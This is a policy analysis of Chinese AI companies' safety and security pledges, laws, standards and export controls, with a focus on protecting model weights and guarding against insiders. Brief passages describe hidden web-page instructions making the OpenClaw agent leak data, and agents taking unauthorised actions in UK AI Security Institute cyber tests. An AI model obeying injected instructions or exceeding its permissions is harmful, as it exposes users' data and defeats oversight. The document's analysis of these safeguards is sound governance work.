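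The 2026 answer is more credible because it is unflattering to the company and agrees with METR and AI Frontiers. In 2025, Zhipu may have misread the question or counted some other document as a framework, but its answer did not identify one. In 2026 it also told the institute that it has an internal plan for controlling future, more general AI, and that it has not published the plan because the field is changing quickly and much remains uncertain.

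The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and its index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI. The evidence for those two is METR's list, so one of them may have published something since. On the available evidence, the position in late 2026 is still the one AI Frontiers described in 2025, and the evidence is strongest for Zhipu.

As a result, there is no Chinese framework that explains how these companies secure their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which studied other companies' frameworks, found in August 2024 that every one committed the developer to protecting a model's weights against more sophisticated thieves as the model comes closer to being able to help with, say, biological weapons or cyberattacks. A similar framework from Zhipu would show outsiders which abilities the company considers dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and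 what sort of attacker it expects to keep out.

Companies outside China have also failed to publish safety frameworks. METR's list accounts for all twenty Seoul signatories, and only twelve of them appear under published company policies. Mistral of France, Inflection AI of the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi are listed as missing frameworks, as are the three Chinese companies. IBM and Samsung have published documents that METR lists separately. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Mistral an F for its safety framework and Zhipu a D-minus. But Nvidia and Magic, which signed on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI, have both published frameworks.

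A template would not have been hard to find. METR offers example frameworks, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a detailed framework, as AI Frontiers notes, although the lab had not signed the Seoul Commitments.

Readers would also learn less from a published framework than they might hope. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each of the eight American commitments. Weight security had the lowest average score, 22.9%, even though the American text on it is much more specific than the Seoul one. The study acknowledges that companies have a legitimate reason to withhold details, since a full description of their defences would help an attacker. A low score therefore shows that outsiders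 know little about a company's defences, but the weights may still be well guarded, and the same caution applies to Zhipu.

Zhipu now has a concrete reason to care about the clause. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company planned to spend the time on safety evaluation with vetted security partners. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

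This is close to what the Seoul text calls for, except that Zhipu had not told the public in advance which capabilities would trigger a delay or what would end it. For those two weeks, Zhipu also held weights that were unreleased, as the Seoul text uses the term, and that it said were risky to release. It described safeguards that included systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run on the developer's own servers, so an employee who copied the weights during the delay would have had the model without either.

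## What has been promised since December 2024?

Chinese companies and industry bodies have made several promises since December 2024, but none is known to cover model weights or insiders, the two main gaps in the Commitments. The 2025 Framework, the seven-point version of the Commitments, repeats the clauses on data and infrastructure almost word for word. The 2026 pledges mostly concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. As far as their terms are known, these pledges restrict what the software may do but do not cover a company's own staff. CAICT also announced a plan to test whether signatories keep their promises, but the tests it has published since examine how models and agents behave.

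### What changed in the 2025 Framework

CAICT and its partners released the 2025 Framework on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference describes the Framework as an update of the Commitments that leaves the first five pledges unchanged, revises the sixth and adds a seventh.

| Part of the text | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
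| English title | "Safety" | "Security and Safety" (the Chinese word is still *anquan*) |
| Who speaks in the preamble | The companies | Members of a research network |
| III, data | "User-uploaded database" | "User-uploaded knowledge base" |
| IV, infrastructure | Monitoring, penetration tests, incident response | No change of substance |
| VI, frontier research | Names agents and robots as areas for research | Drops both, adds the prevention of misuse |
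| VII, cooperation | Absent | International exchange, public education, skills training |

The new wording in Commitment III is probably just a better translation, and the security clauses are as vague as they were in 2024. CAICT had seven months to reconsider the text and did reopen it, but added nothing about model weights or employees.

The revised sixth pledge comes closest to addressing the security of model weights. Companies promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Someone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a company that takes this pledge seriously has a reason to guard its weights. The safety frameworks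 that METR studied make that connection explicitly, but the Chinese pledge does not, and Concordia AI notes that it leaves the frontier risks undefined. A company could keep the promise by studying how criminals might use its chatbot, without checking whether its own weights are secure.

Under Commitment VII, companies promise to share experience and best practices in identifying and controlling risks. That might include advice on protecting servers, but the text does not mention it.

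### Who stands behind it

The 2025 Framework is written in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name describes it as a "network", which AI Frontiers considers more accurate. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and Tsinghua University, which serves as its hub. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award.

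Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under China's main economic planning agency, confirmed at the Shanghai session that the government supports CnAISDA. Concordia AI describes this as the first public confirmation by an official. But in 2025 the network had no staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers, which saw it mainly as China's voice in international discussions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also thinks the government backs it chiefly because it wants a part in global governance. Such a network can add prestige to a pledge, but it isn't equipped to inspect a company's servers.

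In practice, CAICT remained in charge. According to the preamble, CAICT leads the initiative, and Yu presented the text with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Lab and another think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT's account of the launch lists no company among the presenters.

### Did DeepSeek stay away from a second round?

AI Frontiers wrote that some key players, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If true, DeepSeek's absence would be significant because it had signed the first set only seven months earlier.

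A reader commented that the article was highly misleading. According to the reader, the "second round" was only AIIA's plan for future follow-up work, so companies had not signed it. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed, in July 2025, how they were carrying out the original Commitments.

Neither account fits the documents completely. The 2025 Framework is written as a pledge, not a work plan, with the same clauses as before and a preamble that adopts them as a code of conduct. The reader who took it for a work plan may have been thinking of CAICT's statement on the launch, which ends with a plan to work with "the companies that have signed" to put the Framework into practice through disclosure, testing and verification.

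The reader has the better case on signatures, though. The "we" in the preamble refers to members of CnAISDA, and the members that AI Frontiers lists are universities, laboratories and think tanks. AI Frontiers does not name any company that signed a second time. Concordia AI found five new names on a website that CAICT and AIIA had set up for the Commitments: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. They joined "the original group of 17 companies", which includes DeepSeek. Together, the two groups match CAICT's figure of 22 signatories in January 2026. If AI Frontiers meant the five newcomers, DeepSeek was not among them because it had already signed.

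There is no good evidence that DeepSeek refused anything in July 2025. There is also no evidence that it, or any other original signatory, separately accepted the new text. Concordia AI lists the additional signatories among the changes in the updated version, which suggests that a single list of signatories carried over from the old text to the new one. The original companies could still argue that they never agreed to the parts on misuse and international cooperation. That argument would not apply to the security clauses, which they accepted in 2024 in nearly the same words.

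### The agent safety commitments of February 2026

The sixth pledge no longer mentioned agents in 2025, but thirteen Chinese companies signed separate AI agent safety commitments in early February 2026 under AIIA's leadership, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The newsletter does not name the companies or give the wording. AIIA's plenary meeting on 3 February would have been a natural occasion for the signing, but SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* lists a joint initiative on green AI and six research publications, and no pledge on agents. It is therefore unclear whether DeepSeek signed, or whether the companies promised anything about agents' permissions, identities or logs.

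AIIA's other work gives some idea of what it had in mind. In early 2026 many people in China began using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model run commands, open files and control a browser on the user's computer. China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned in March that hidden instructions in a web page could make OpenClaw leak data. In April AIIA published a guide to deploying agents like OpenClaw, based on three principles: trustworthy operation, controllable permissions and traceable risks. CAICT and Tencent's cloud company helped write it.

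The guide addresses both the companies that provide such agents and those that use them, and an AI developer is often both. If an engineer runs an agent on her work computer, the agent may be able to open everything she can, and an outsider who tricks it gains some of her access. Limiting the agent's permissions would reduce what the outsider could take. But the guide is advice, and it would not change the engineer's own access.

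Concordia AI reports that AIIA has concentrated on cloud providers, collecting their good practices and testing their security. This suggests that the February commitments are more likely to cover agents that companies offer to customers than a developer's own staff and internal systems, though this is only a reasonable guess without the text of the commitments.

### Two more agent pledges in 2026

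The next pledge came on 13 July 2026, when 31 companies became the first signatories of a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal information. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's Volcengine among them, and says the China Internet Association issued the pact. 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) adds the delivery company Meituan. The pact overlaps with Commitment III, since a user's chats with an agent are operational data. A rule on how a company "uses" personal data could in principle stop an employee from browsing those chats, but neither report mentions staff access.

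Four days later the 2026 World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Safety was prominent throughout, according to Sixth Tone, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, had noticed more discussion of cybersecurity in China. The conference is not known to have produced a third version of the Commitments. The Cyberspace Administration of China presented a ten-point initiative on cooperation between AI agents, which Yicai's *《智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议》发布* (2026) prints in full, but the initiative is a government appeal to other countries and contains no company pledge.

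CAICT and 19 other organisations made a more detailed promise on 4 November 2026, when they issued a Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The fourth of its eight measures deals with security. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names 18 of the 20 founders. At least nine have signed the Commitments, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu. DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax are not among the 18.

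An English-language reader could easily overestimate the security measure. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) summarises it as better cybersecurity against "system vulnerabilities and malicious exploits", which sounds like a promise about the companies' systems in general. The Chinese wording in Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) is about agents. The founders will:

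- assess risks in advance, monitor agents as they run, control their behaviour and cut them off when something goes wrong;
- try to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills (add-on instructions for agents) come from reliable sources;
- share information about risks and respond to them jointly;
- guard against agents that exceed their permissions, leak private data or get out of control.

The promise about reliable sources goes beyond the Commitments, which omit suppliers. It matters because an attacker can get inside a company through a malicious plug-in. The founders promise only to "strive to ensure" (努力保障) that sources are reliable, and only for what goes into an agent. They also agree to accept supervision by industry organisations and the public, which is slightly more specific than the "all stakeholders" of the Commitments, but 快科技 reports no procedure for it.

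AI agents sometimes exceed their permissions. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, cites 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in controlled cyber tests of agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. None of these actions caused any known harm.

In an interview with Science and Technology Daily, Zhu Dianjun, a vice president of Tencent, went further than the convention. He described a system in which each agent has a defined identity and limited permissions, people can stop it at any time, and the software automatically blocks high-risk operations. A unified account system for agents records every data access, tool use and task. The Commitments do not include such permissions and usage logs for employees. Zhu was describing how Tencent manages its agents, and did not say that it applies the same controls to people.

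If the engineer who takes an unreleased model home copies the weights herself, the November convention does not apply. If she tells an agent to copy them, it might apply, since the convention's founders promise to monitor agents and control their behaviour. But an agent that uses only the access she already has is not exceeding its permissions, so a company that had set those permissions too broadly could let the copy go through and still claim to have controlled the agent.

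Some of these promises may soon become mandatory. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reports that drafting of a mandatory national standard on agent security began in July, and that China Mobile, which signed the Commitments, is among the lead drafters.

### Has CAICT begun to verify the promises?

CAICT's July 2025 plan relied on both disclosure and testing. CAICT had begun collecting companies' practices in March, and by the time of the conference the new website summarised 43 common ones. Concordia AI found these disclosures "relatively generic". Testing has been slower, and in January 2026 CAICT still described checking companies' disclosures as future work.

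At AIIA's February plenary, Yu Xiaohui listed a national testing and validation platform and stronger industry self-discipline as two separate aims for the alliance that year. SESEC's summary describes the platform as a way to spur innovation and does not connect it with the Commitments. The alliance had 1,439 member organisations by then, while only 22 companies had signed the Commitments.

CAICT did expand its testing of AI products. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, also from February, added tests for deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and the safety of agents. The published results had narrowed in 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. According to Concordia AI, these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

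Such tests could help verify Commitment II, on testing models, and the part of Commitment III that forbids models to give out protected data. They cannot show whether a company encrypts its stored chats or which employees can read them. CAICT has also historically published its results without naming the companies, so customers cannot find out how a particular signatory performed.

AIIA's security tests of cloud providers are closer to what Commitment IV calls for, because they examine the platforms that agents run on. Several signatories, including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, sell cloud services. But Concordia AI, which reported the tests, does not name the providers or give any results. Tests of the servers a company rents to customers also might not cover the servers it uses to train its models.

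## What do Chinese law and standards already require?

Chinese law already requires most of what companies promise in Commitments III and IV, and is stricter in places. Companies must keep network logs for at least six months, decide which employees may handle personal data, and report serious incidents within hours. The Commitments go further mainly on penetration tests, poisoned training data and leaks through a model's answers. None of the main data and security laws mentions model weights, though their definition of data is broad enough to include them. A voluntary national standard covers the servers used for training, and draft export controls cover the transfer of large models abroad.

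### The binding rules

Three laws and one set of State Council regulations contain the main duties.

| Rule | In force | Protecting systems and data | After an incident | Highest fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | 2017; amended version from January 2026 | Article 23: name a responsible person, block intrusions, keep logs for six months, encrypt important data | Article 27: activate an emergency plan and report to the authorities | 2 million yuan for a mass data leak, 10 million for the gravest damage |
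| Data Security Law | September 2021 | Article 27: manage data security at every stage and train staff | Article 29: tell users and the authorities promptly | 2 million yuan for a mass leak, 10 million for offences involving "core" state data |
| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | Article 51: encrypt data, set staff permissions, train staff | Article 57: act at once and notify the authorities and the people affected | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
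| Network Data Security Management Regulations | January 2025 | Article 9: use encryption, backups, access control and authentication | Article 11: activate an emergency plan and inform those harmed | Mostly those of the three laws |

"Important data" is a legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. Core data is a smaller and more sensitive category.

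The regulations in the last row of the table overlap most with the Commitments. The State Council published them in September 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025, eight days after the date Concordia AI gives for the signing of the Commitments. The companies therefore promised to protect operational data with encryption and access controls about a week before the law required them to. Article 19 also requires providers of generative AI to manage the security of their training data, but it does not mention poisoning.

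Article 51 of the Personal Information Protection Law is the most relevant provision on insiders. It requires companies to set reasonable limits on who may do what with personal information, and to give employees regular security training. This comes close to least privilege, which the Commitments leave out. A company that let every engineer search all user chats would struggle to defend those permissions as reasonable. The law also requires regular compliance audits. Under rules from 2025, a company that handles the data of more than 10 million people must complete an audit at least every two years, but it may conduct the audit itself.

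The October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added Article 20 on AI, under which the state will support research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. The newsletter AI Safety in China points out that the article is in a chapter on what the state does to promote cybersecurity, and that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. The amendment's higher fines matter more, because they apply to any company that runs a network and neglects to secure it.

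The law also sets deadlines, whereas Commitment IV has none and does not expressly promise to repair flaws. Since November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required most companies to report a "relatively major" cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. A leak of more than a million people's personal information counts as relatively major. The 2025 regulations also require companies to fix flaws in a product or service immediately, and to report those that threaten national security or the public interest within 24 hours.

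### Are model weights data?

The four texts do not mention model weights, but a lawyer could make a good case that the texts cover them. The 2025 regulations define network data as electronic data that someone processes or generates through a network. The weights of a model on a connected training cluster fit that description. If that reading is right, Article 9 requires the company to protect the weights with access controls and to guard against their illegal acquisition and use. The law would then be broader than Commitment III, which probably does not cover weights.

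The law gives a company little idea of what it would have to do to protect a model's weights. The detailed duties concern personal information and important data, and weights do not clearly count as either. No provision specifies who may copy a model or what level of protection a valuable one needs. A regulator could use Article 9 against a company that left its weights on an open server, but it would be much harder to use against a company that had ordinary passwords and whose own engineer took a model.

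### The national standard on generative AI

The most detailed rules on the systems that AI developers run are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued on 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation dated May 2026.

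The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. But according to its introduction, the standard supports the filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion. Companies need the Cyberspace Administration's approval to offer such services, so they have a strong reason to comply. CSET is unsure how enforceable the stricter parts are, because competition in the industry is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

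Clause 5.5, the most important one for model security, requires providers to separate the training environment from the inference environment, where models answer users, to prevent data leaks and improper access. They can do this physically, by using different servers with no shared hardware, or logically, for example with separate virtual networks and lists that control which machines may connect. An assessor checks whether the provider has such measures.

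The clause addresses a real weakness, because inference servers have to accept requests from the public and are therefore easier to attack than machines that only staff can reach. With proper separation, an intruder who takes over a chatbot's server cannot move directly to the training cluster, where the company may keep its next model. But separation does not protect the copy of the model on the inference server, or restrict engineers who already work inside the training environment.

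Several other clauses bear on security:

- **Development tools (5.1b).** Providers must regularly audit their code and development frameworks, and fix the vulnerabilities they find.
- **Backdoors (5.1c).** They must regularly inspect the model for backdoors and deal with any they discover.
- **Malicious inputs (5.3a).** They must continuously monitor what users enter, to prevent injection attacks and data theft.
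- **Backups (6.6).** They must be able to restore their data, models and tools.

The first of these goes beyond Commitment IV in two ways. It clearly applies to development as well as deployment, and it requires repairs.

The standard also sets rules for the annotators who label training data. They must pass an assessment before they are authorised, the company must be able to withdraw that authorisation, and the person who labels an item may not also review it. These are familiar controls on insiders, and the last is a form of two-person approval, but here they mainly serve to keep the labels accurate. The standard has no similar rules for engineers who can access the model weights.

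Most of the numbers in the document concern what a model tells its users. For instance, companies should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk. An assessor puts a random sample of at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The document covers the separation of training and inference in two sentences, without numbers. CSET's translators again had to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. The drafters' own English title uses "security", but the translators mostly chose "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage.

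#### DeepSeek's part in it

DeepSeek helped to draft the standard. It is listed under its full company name among 41 drafting organisations, which also include Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu, Huawei's cloud company, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not Zhipu or Tencent. The individual drafters include a Wu Shaoqing, who is very likely the Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek that AI Safety in China identifies as a co-author of an article in *Science* on Chinese AI regulation.

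DeepSeek's role means that it knew the requirements long before they took effect, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek complies with them. The list does not show who wrote which clause, so DeepSeek may have had no part in the one on separating environments. Its database was exposed three months before the agencies issued the standard.

### TC260's guidance

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, administers the standard and also publishes broader guidance on AI risks. It published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in September 2024, three months before the companies signed the Commitments. The framework warns that attackers could steal or alter a model's parameters (weights), and that this could leak "business secrets". Like CAICT's December 2024 report, it treats stolen parameters as a risk to models and algorithms, and leaked data as a separate risk.

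The framework describes this risk but proposes little to reduce it. Its technical measures for models and algorithms are to make them easier to explain and to set standards for secure development. It does not recommend encrypting the weights, restricting who can copy them or logging who opens them. It lists unauthorised access as a cause of data leaks, but does not distinguish between outsiders and staff. It also warns about employees pasting confidential material into a chatbot, but that risk arises at organisations that use AI and has little to do with an AI developer's engineers stealing a model.

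Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a declaration and the second as an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures across an AI system's life cycle. These include checking outside tools for vulnerabilities during deployment and keeping logs during operation. Geopolitechs' summary doesn't mention stolen weights or insiders, though the full text might. TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026, which may have filled gaps in the 2024 text. The first two versions are non-binding technical guidance.

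TC260 also published guidelines on AI emergencies in September 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines cover data leaks and attacks such as tampering with a model, and sort incidents into four levels of severity, with a mass leak of sensitive personal data at the second-highest. They recommend real-time monitoring of a model's inputs, outputs and parameters (weights). This would help a company notice if someone altered the weights, but not necessarily if someone copied them, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

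### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November. Under a temporary rule that applied immediately, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreign party, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. The rule lasts until the new list takes effect.

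The proposal does reach model weights. A large model needs a licence if it meets any one of three conditions, as 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

A model trained on important data would also need a licence, and companies could not export one trained on core data at all.

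What counts as an export depends on whether the technology itself leaves China. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts, while offering it to foreigners through an app or an API (an interface for other programs) does not. Users of an app or API receive only the model's answers, and the weights stay on the company's machines.

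The controls treat openly published models leniently. They do not apply to technology that is already public, and future open-source releases will receive automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). A company could thus publish a model's weights worldwide with little difficulty, but might need an ordinary licence to install the same model, unreleased, for a single foreign customer. The exemption for public technology would not cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which 荣 names as a closed model above the 2-trillion threshold. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration by late October and had since published models or licensed them abroad, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary that defends the policy.

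The rules are less clear for technical staff. Announcement 48 does not mention them, and its list of events that a company must register does not include an engineer's move to a foreign company. However, *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, an analysis by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, finds that regulations on foreign investment in force since July extend the technology export rules to technical services that form part of an investment. A company that sends engineers to set up a restricted model at its new overseas subsidiary might therefore need a licence for that work.

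The government has shown that it cares about such moves. The agent start-up Manus moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. China's planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026. 荣 thinks the case helped bring about the new controls.

These rules show that the state regards the weights of large models as a strategic asset, a view that does not appear in the Commitments. But the rules govern what a company chooses to send abroad and do not require it to protect its models from theft.

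### Duty by duty

| Duty | In the Commitments | In binding law | In standards, guidance or draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt operational data | Yes (III) | Yes | – |
| Control access to data | Yes (III) | Yes, including limits on which staff may handle personal data | – |
| Detect poisoned training data | Yes (III) | Only a general duty to secure training data | Inspect models for backdoors |
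| Stop models from giving out protected data | Yes (III) | Only general duties to prevent leaks | Monitor inputs for attempted data theft |
| Monitor systems | Yes (IV) | Yes, and keep logs for six months | Monitor inputs, outputs and parameters |
| Run penetration tests | Yes (IV) | Not by name | Audit code and development tools |
| Prepare for incidents | Yes (IV) | Yes, and report serious ones within hours | Four levels of severity |
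| Fix vulnerabilities | No express promise | Yes | Yes |
| Tell users about a leak | No | Yes, with some exceptions | – |
| Separate training from inference | No | Not by name | Yes |
| Protect unreleased weights | No | Arguably, as network data | Export licences for large models |
| Guard against insiders who take a model | No | Arguably, through access control | Nothing specific in the 2025 standard or TC260's 2024 framework |

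A company that obeys the law has therefore already kept, or nearly kept, its promises on encryption, access control, monitoring and incident response. Its promises on poisoning, penetration tests and the model's answers go modestly further by turning broad legal duties into specific tasks. Even without them, a company that never tested its defences would have trouble showing that it had taken the protective measures the law requires.

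The Commitments could still be useful for disclosure. Chinese law makes companies report to regulators and notify the victims of a leak, but it does not generally make them explain their defences to the public. Under Commitment V, the signatories promise to disclose their governance measures.

If the engineer takes an unreleased model home on a drive, her employer has probably broken none of the Commitments, but a regulator could ask whether its access controls met Article 9 of the 2025 regulations. The temporary export registration does not apply while the drive stays in China, and it does not fit a theft well even if she takes the drive abroad. If she copied only the weights, the company may not have to tell the public or its users. If the drive also holds the chats of more than a million identifiable users, the company must report the leak within four hours and also notify the users, unless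 it can effectively prevent harm to them, in which case it only has to report the leak.

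## What have the signatories disclosed about their own security?

The signatories have disclosed more about how they protect customers' data than about how they protect their own models. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud company, gives the most detailed account. It says that employees need approval to enter the systems that process customers' data, that it records their screens while they work there, and that its security exercises include simulated insiders. CAICT reports that 18 companies disclosed safety practices in July 2025, but the examples it has published are brief and rarely concern employees. In these disclosures, no company explains who may copy an unreleased model.

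The disclosures differ in how far an outsider can rely on them. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- Policy statements, which give a rule or an aim, such as controlling access strictly.
- Described controls, which explain how the company enforces a rule, for instance by making staff log in through a monitored gateway. Outsiders still have to take the company's word for it, but an auditor or a former employee could contradict a specific claim.
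- Certifications, for which an outside body has checked the company against a standard. The public usually can't tell exactly which systems the assessors examined.
- Independently tested evidence, meaning published results from outsiders who inspected the systems or tried to break in.

### What 18 companies published in July 2025

In its January 2026 report, CAICT attributes the 43 practices on the Commitments' website to 18 companies. It says the practices covered topics such as the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-team methods and incident response.

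Of these examples, only incident response corresponds to a specific promise in Commitment IV, and none covers access control. The list is not exhaustive, so the website may well contain entries on encryption or staff access. CAICT's report includes a picture of the site but does not reproduce what each company wrote, so readers cannot tell from it what, if anything, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu disclosed about data and infrastructure.

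CAICT does not name the 18 companies either. If all 18 were among the 22 signatories, at least 13 of the original 17 took part, so DeepSeek probably did, as the reader who disputed the AI Frontiers article said.

It is also unclear whether each of the 43 practices belongs to a single company. If so, the 18 companies disclosed little, and at most five of them could have described a practice for each of the six pledges.

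The exercise collected examples of good practice, not failures. Elsewhere in the report, CAICT complains that information about vulnerabilities and past cases is scattered among companies, and that most companies facing a problem cannot learn from others' experience. A disclosure site could help, but only if companies also used it to describe what had gone wrong.

### CAICT's examples

CAICT's report also describes what individual companies do, though it does not say whether these examples come from the July disclosures.

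iFlytek's example is the most useful for judging internal access. The code audits and penetration tests that it runs on its training platform also cover the interfaces through which other programs use its models, and a web-based management console. The company looks for three kinds of flaw:

- SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary input field;
- ways for a user to exceed their permissions;
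- interfaces that respond to callers who have no authorisation.

The second flaw is the most relevant to insider threats. If an ordinary account can do things that only an administrator should be able to do, an employee can exploit this, probably with less effort than an intruder. CAICT does not report how often iFlytek runs these tests, who carries them out or what the results were.

Tencent's example is AI Infra Guard, a tool its Zhuque Lab developed to scan the software that AI systems run on. It can check 30 kinds of AI component and identify the frameworks used for training. Tencent also uses an inventory of AI components to track newly discovered flaws in them. Such tools are useful because AI systems contain a lot of software from other suppliers. The example shows that Tencent can scan AI infrastructure, but CAICT doesn't say where Tencent runs the scanner, so it is unclear whether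 the company regularly scans its own training servers.

China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI security risks. They cover infrastructure, providing and using AI services, system architecture and security strategy. CAICT does not quote any of the rules, so outsiders can treat the guidelines only as a policy statement.

China Mobile's subsidiary in Fujian province found that human analysts handled security alerts too slowly and that too many alerts were false. It now combines large models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, with smaller specialised ones to analyse the alerts. CAICT reports that this made the work more efficient but gives no figures. The system could help the company meet its promise to monitor infrastructure, provided the models don't misclassify real attacks as false alarms.

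The other examples show how much *anquan* can cover. Alibaba has compliance requirements for personal information, content, intellectual property and 模型安全 (model *anquan*), which might mean protecting the weights or only preventing harmful answers. Ant Group's "safety fence" for one of its assistants analyses users' intentions, emotions and topics to keep the answers acceptable, and does not control access to Ant's servers.

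China Unicom, a state telecoms carrier not known to have signed the Commitments, provides the example that comes closest to addressing insiders. It checks its AI applications for data leaks and misuse of permissions at every stage, including training. Most such misuse is by people who already have some legitimate access, or by someone using their accounts.

All of these examples reflect well on the companies, and CAICT is not a detached observer. In its preface, it thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and China Unicom, among others, for their help with the report. CAICT proposes future checks on disclosures and suggests using sandbox tests (trials in an isolated environment) and working with third parties. It cites as a model a programme in Singapore in which AI systems from companies in several countries were tested under a common framework and the results were published in a report.

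### Volcano Engine's account of staff access

Volcano Engine's *Generative AI Security White Paper* (2025) is far more specific than CAICT's examples. It mainly concerns Ark, a platform where businesses use ByteDance's Doubao models and those of other developers. Volcano Engine had 49.2% of China's public cloud market for large models in the first half of 2025, according to figures it cites from the market research firm IDC.

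#### Customers' data

Ark processes a customer's data in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other customers' tasks. Volcano Engine describes what happens when one of its employees needs to carry out maintenance there:

1. The employee obtains approval.
2. The employee enters through a bastion host, a guarded gateway for maintenance work.
3. The system restricts dangerous operations inside the sandbox.
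4. The company records the screen for the whole session, so that it can later trace what the employee did.

Volcano Engine says this is meant to reduce the risk of wrongdoing by its own people. The Commitments contain nothing as specific. The approval step resembles two-person approval, but the company does not explain who approves, whether the approver can be from the employee's own team, or who watches the recordings.

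The white paper also partly clarifies whose authorisation counts, which Commitment III leaves open. For customers who rent servers or use its machine learning platform, Volcano Engine promises not to access their data without their authorisation, so a manager at the company could not authorise an engineer to browse it. The company does not state who authorises maintenance on Ark.

Some of the controls let customers check for problems themselves, such as an unexpected login. Ark gives them logs of sandbox logins, connections from the sandbox to outside networks, attempts to break out of it, blocked commands and encryption key use. But Volcano Engine produces these logs, so customers have to trust that they are complete.

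Two optional features further reduce how much customers need to trust Volcano Engine. Customers who adapt a model with their own data can hold the encryption keys themselves, withdraw Volcano Engine's access at any time, and compare its records with those of their own key system. Customers can also run a model on hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and issues a report on the state of the environment. They can verify this report offline. Volcano Engine claims that this setup prevents even the cloud provider from reading the data.

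These protections are for business customers, so the white paper is poor evidence of how ByteDance handles users' chats in its consumer apps.

#### Insider tests and training data

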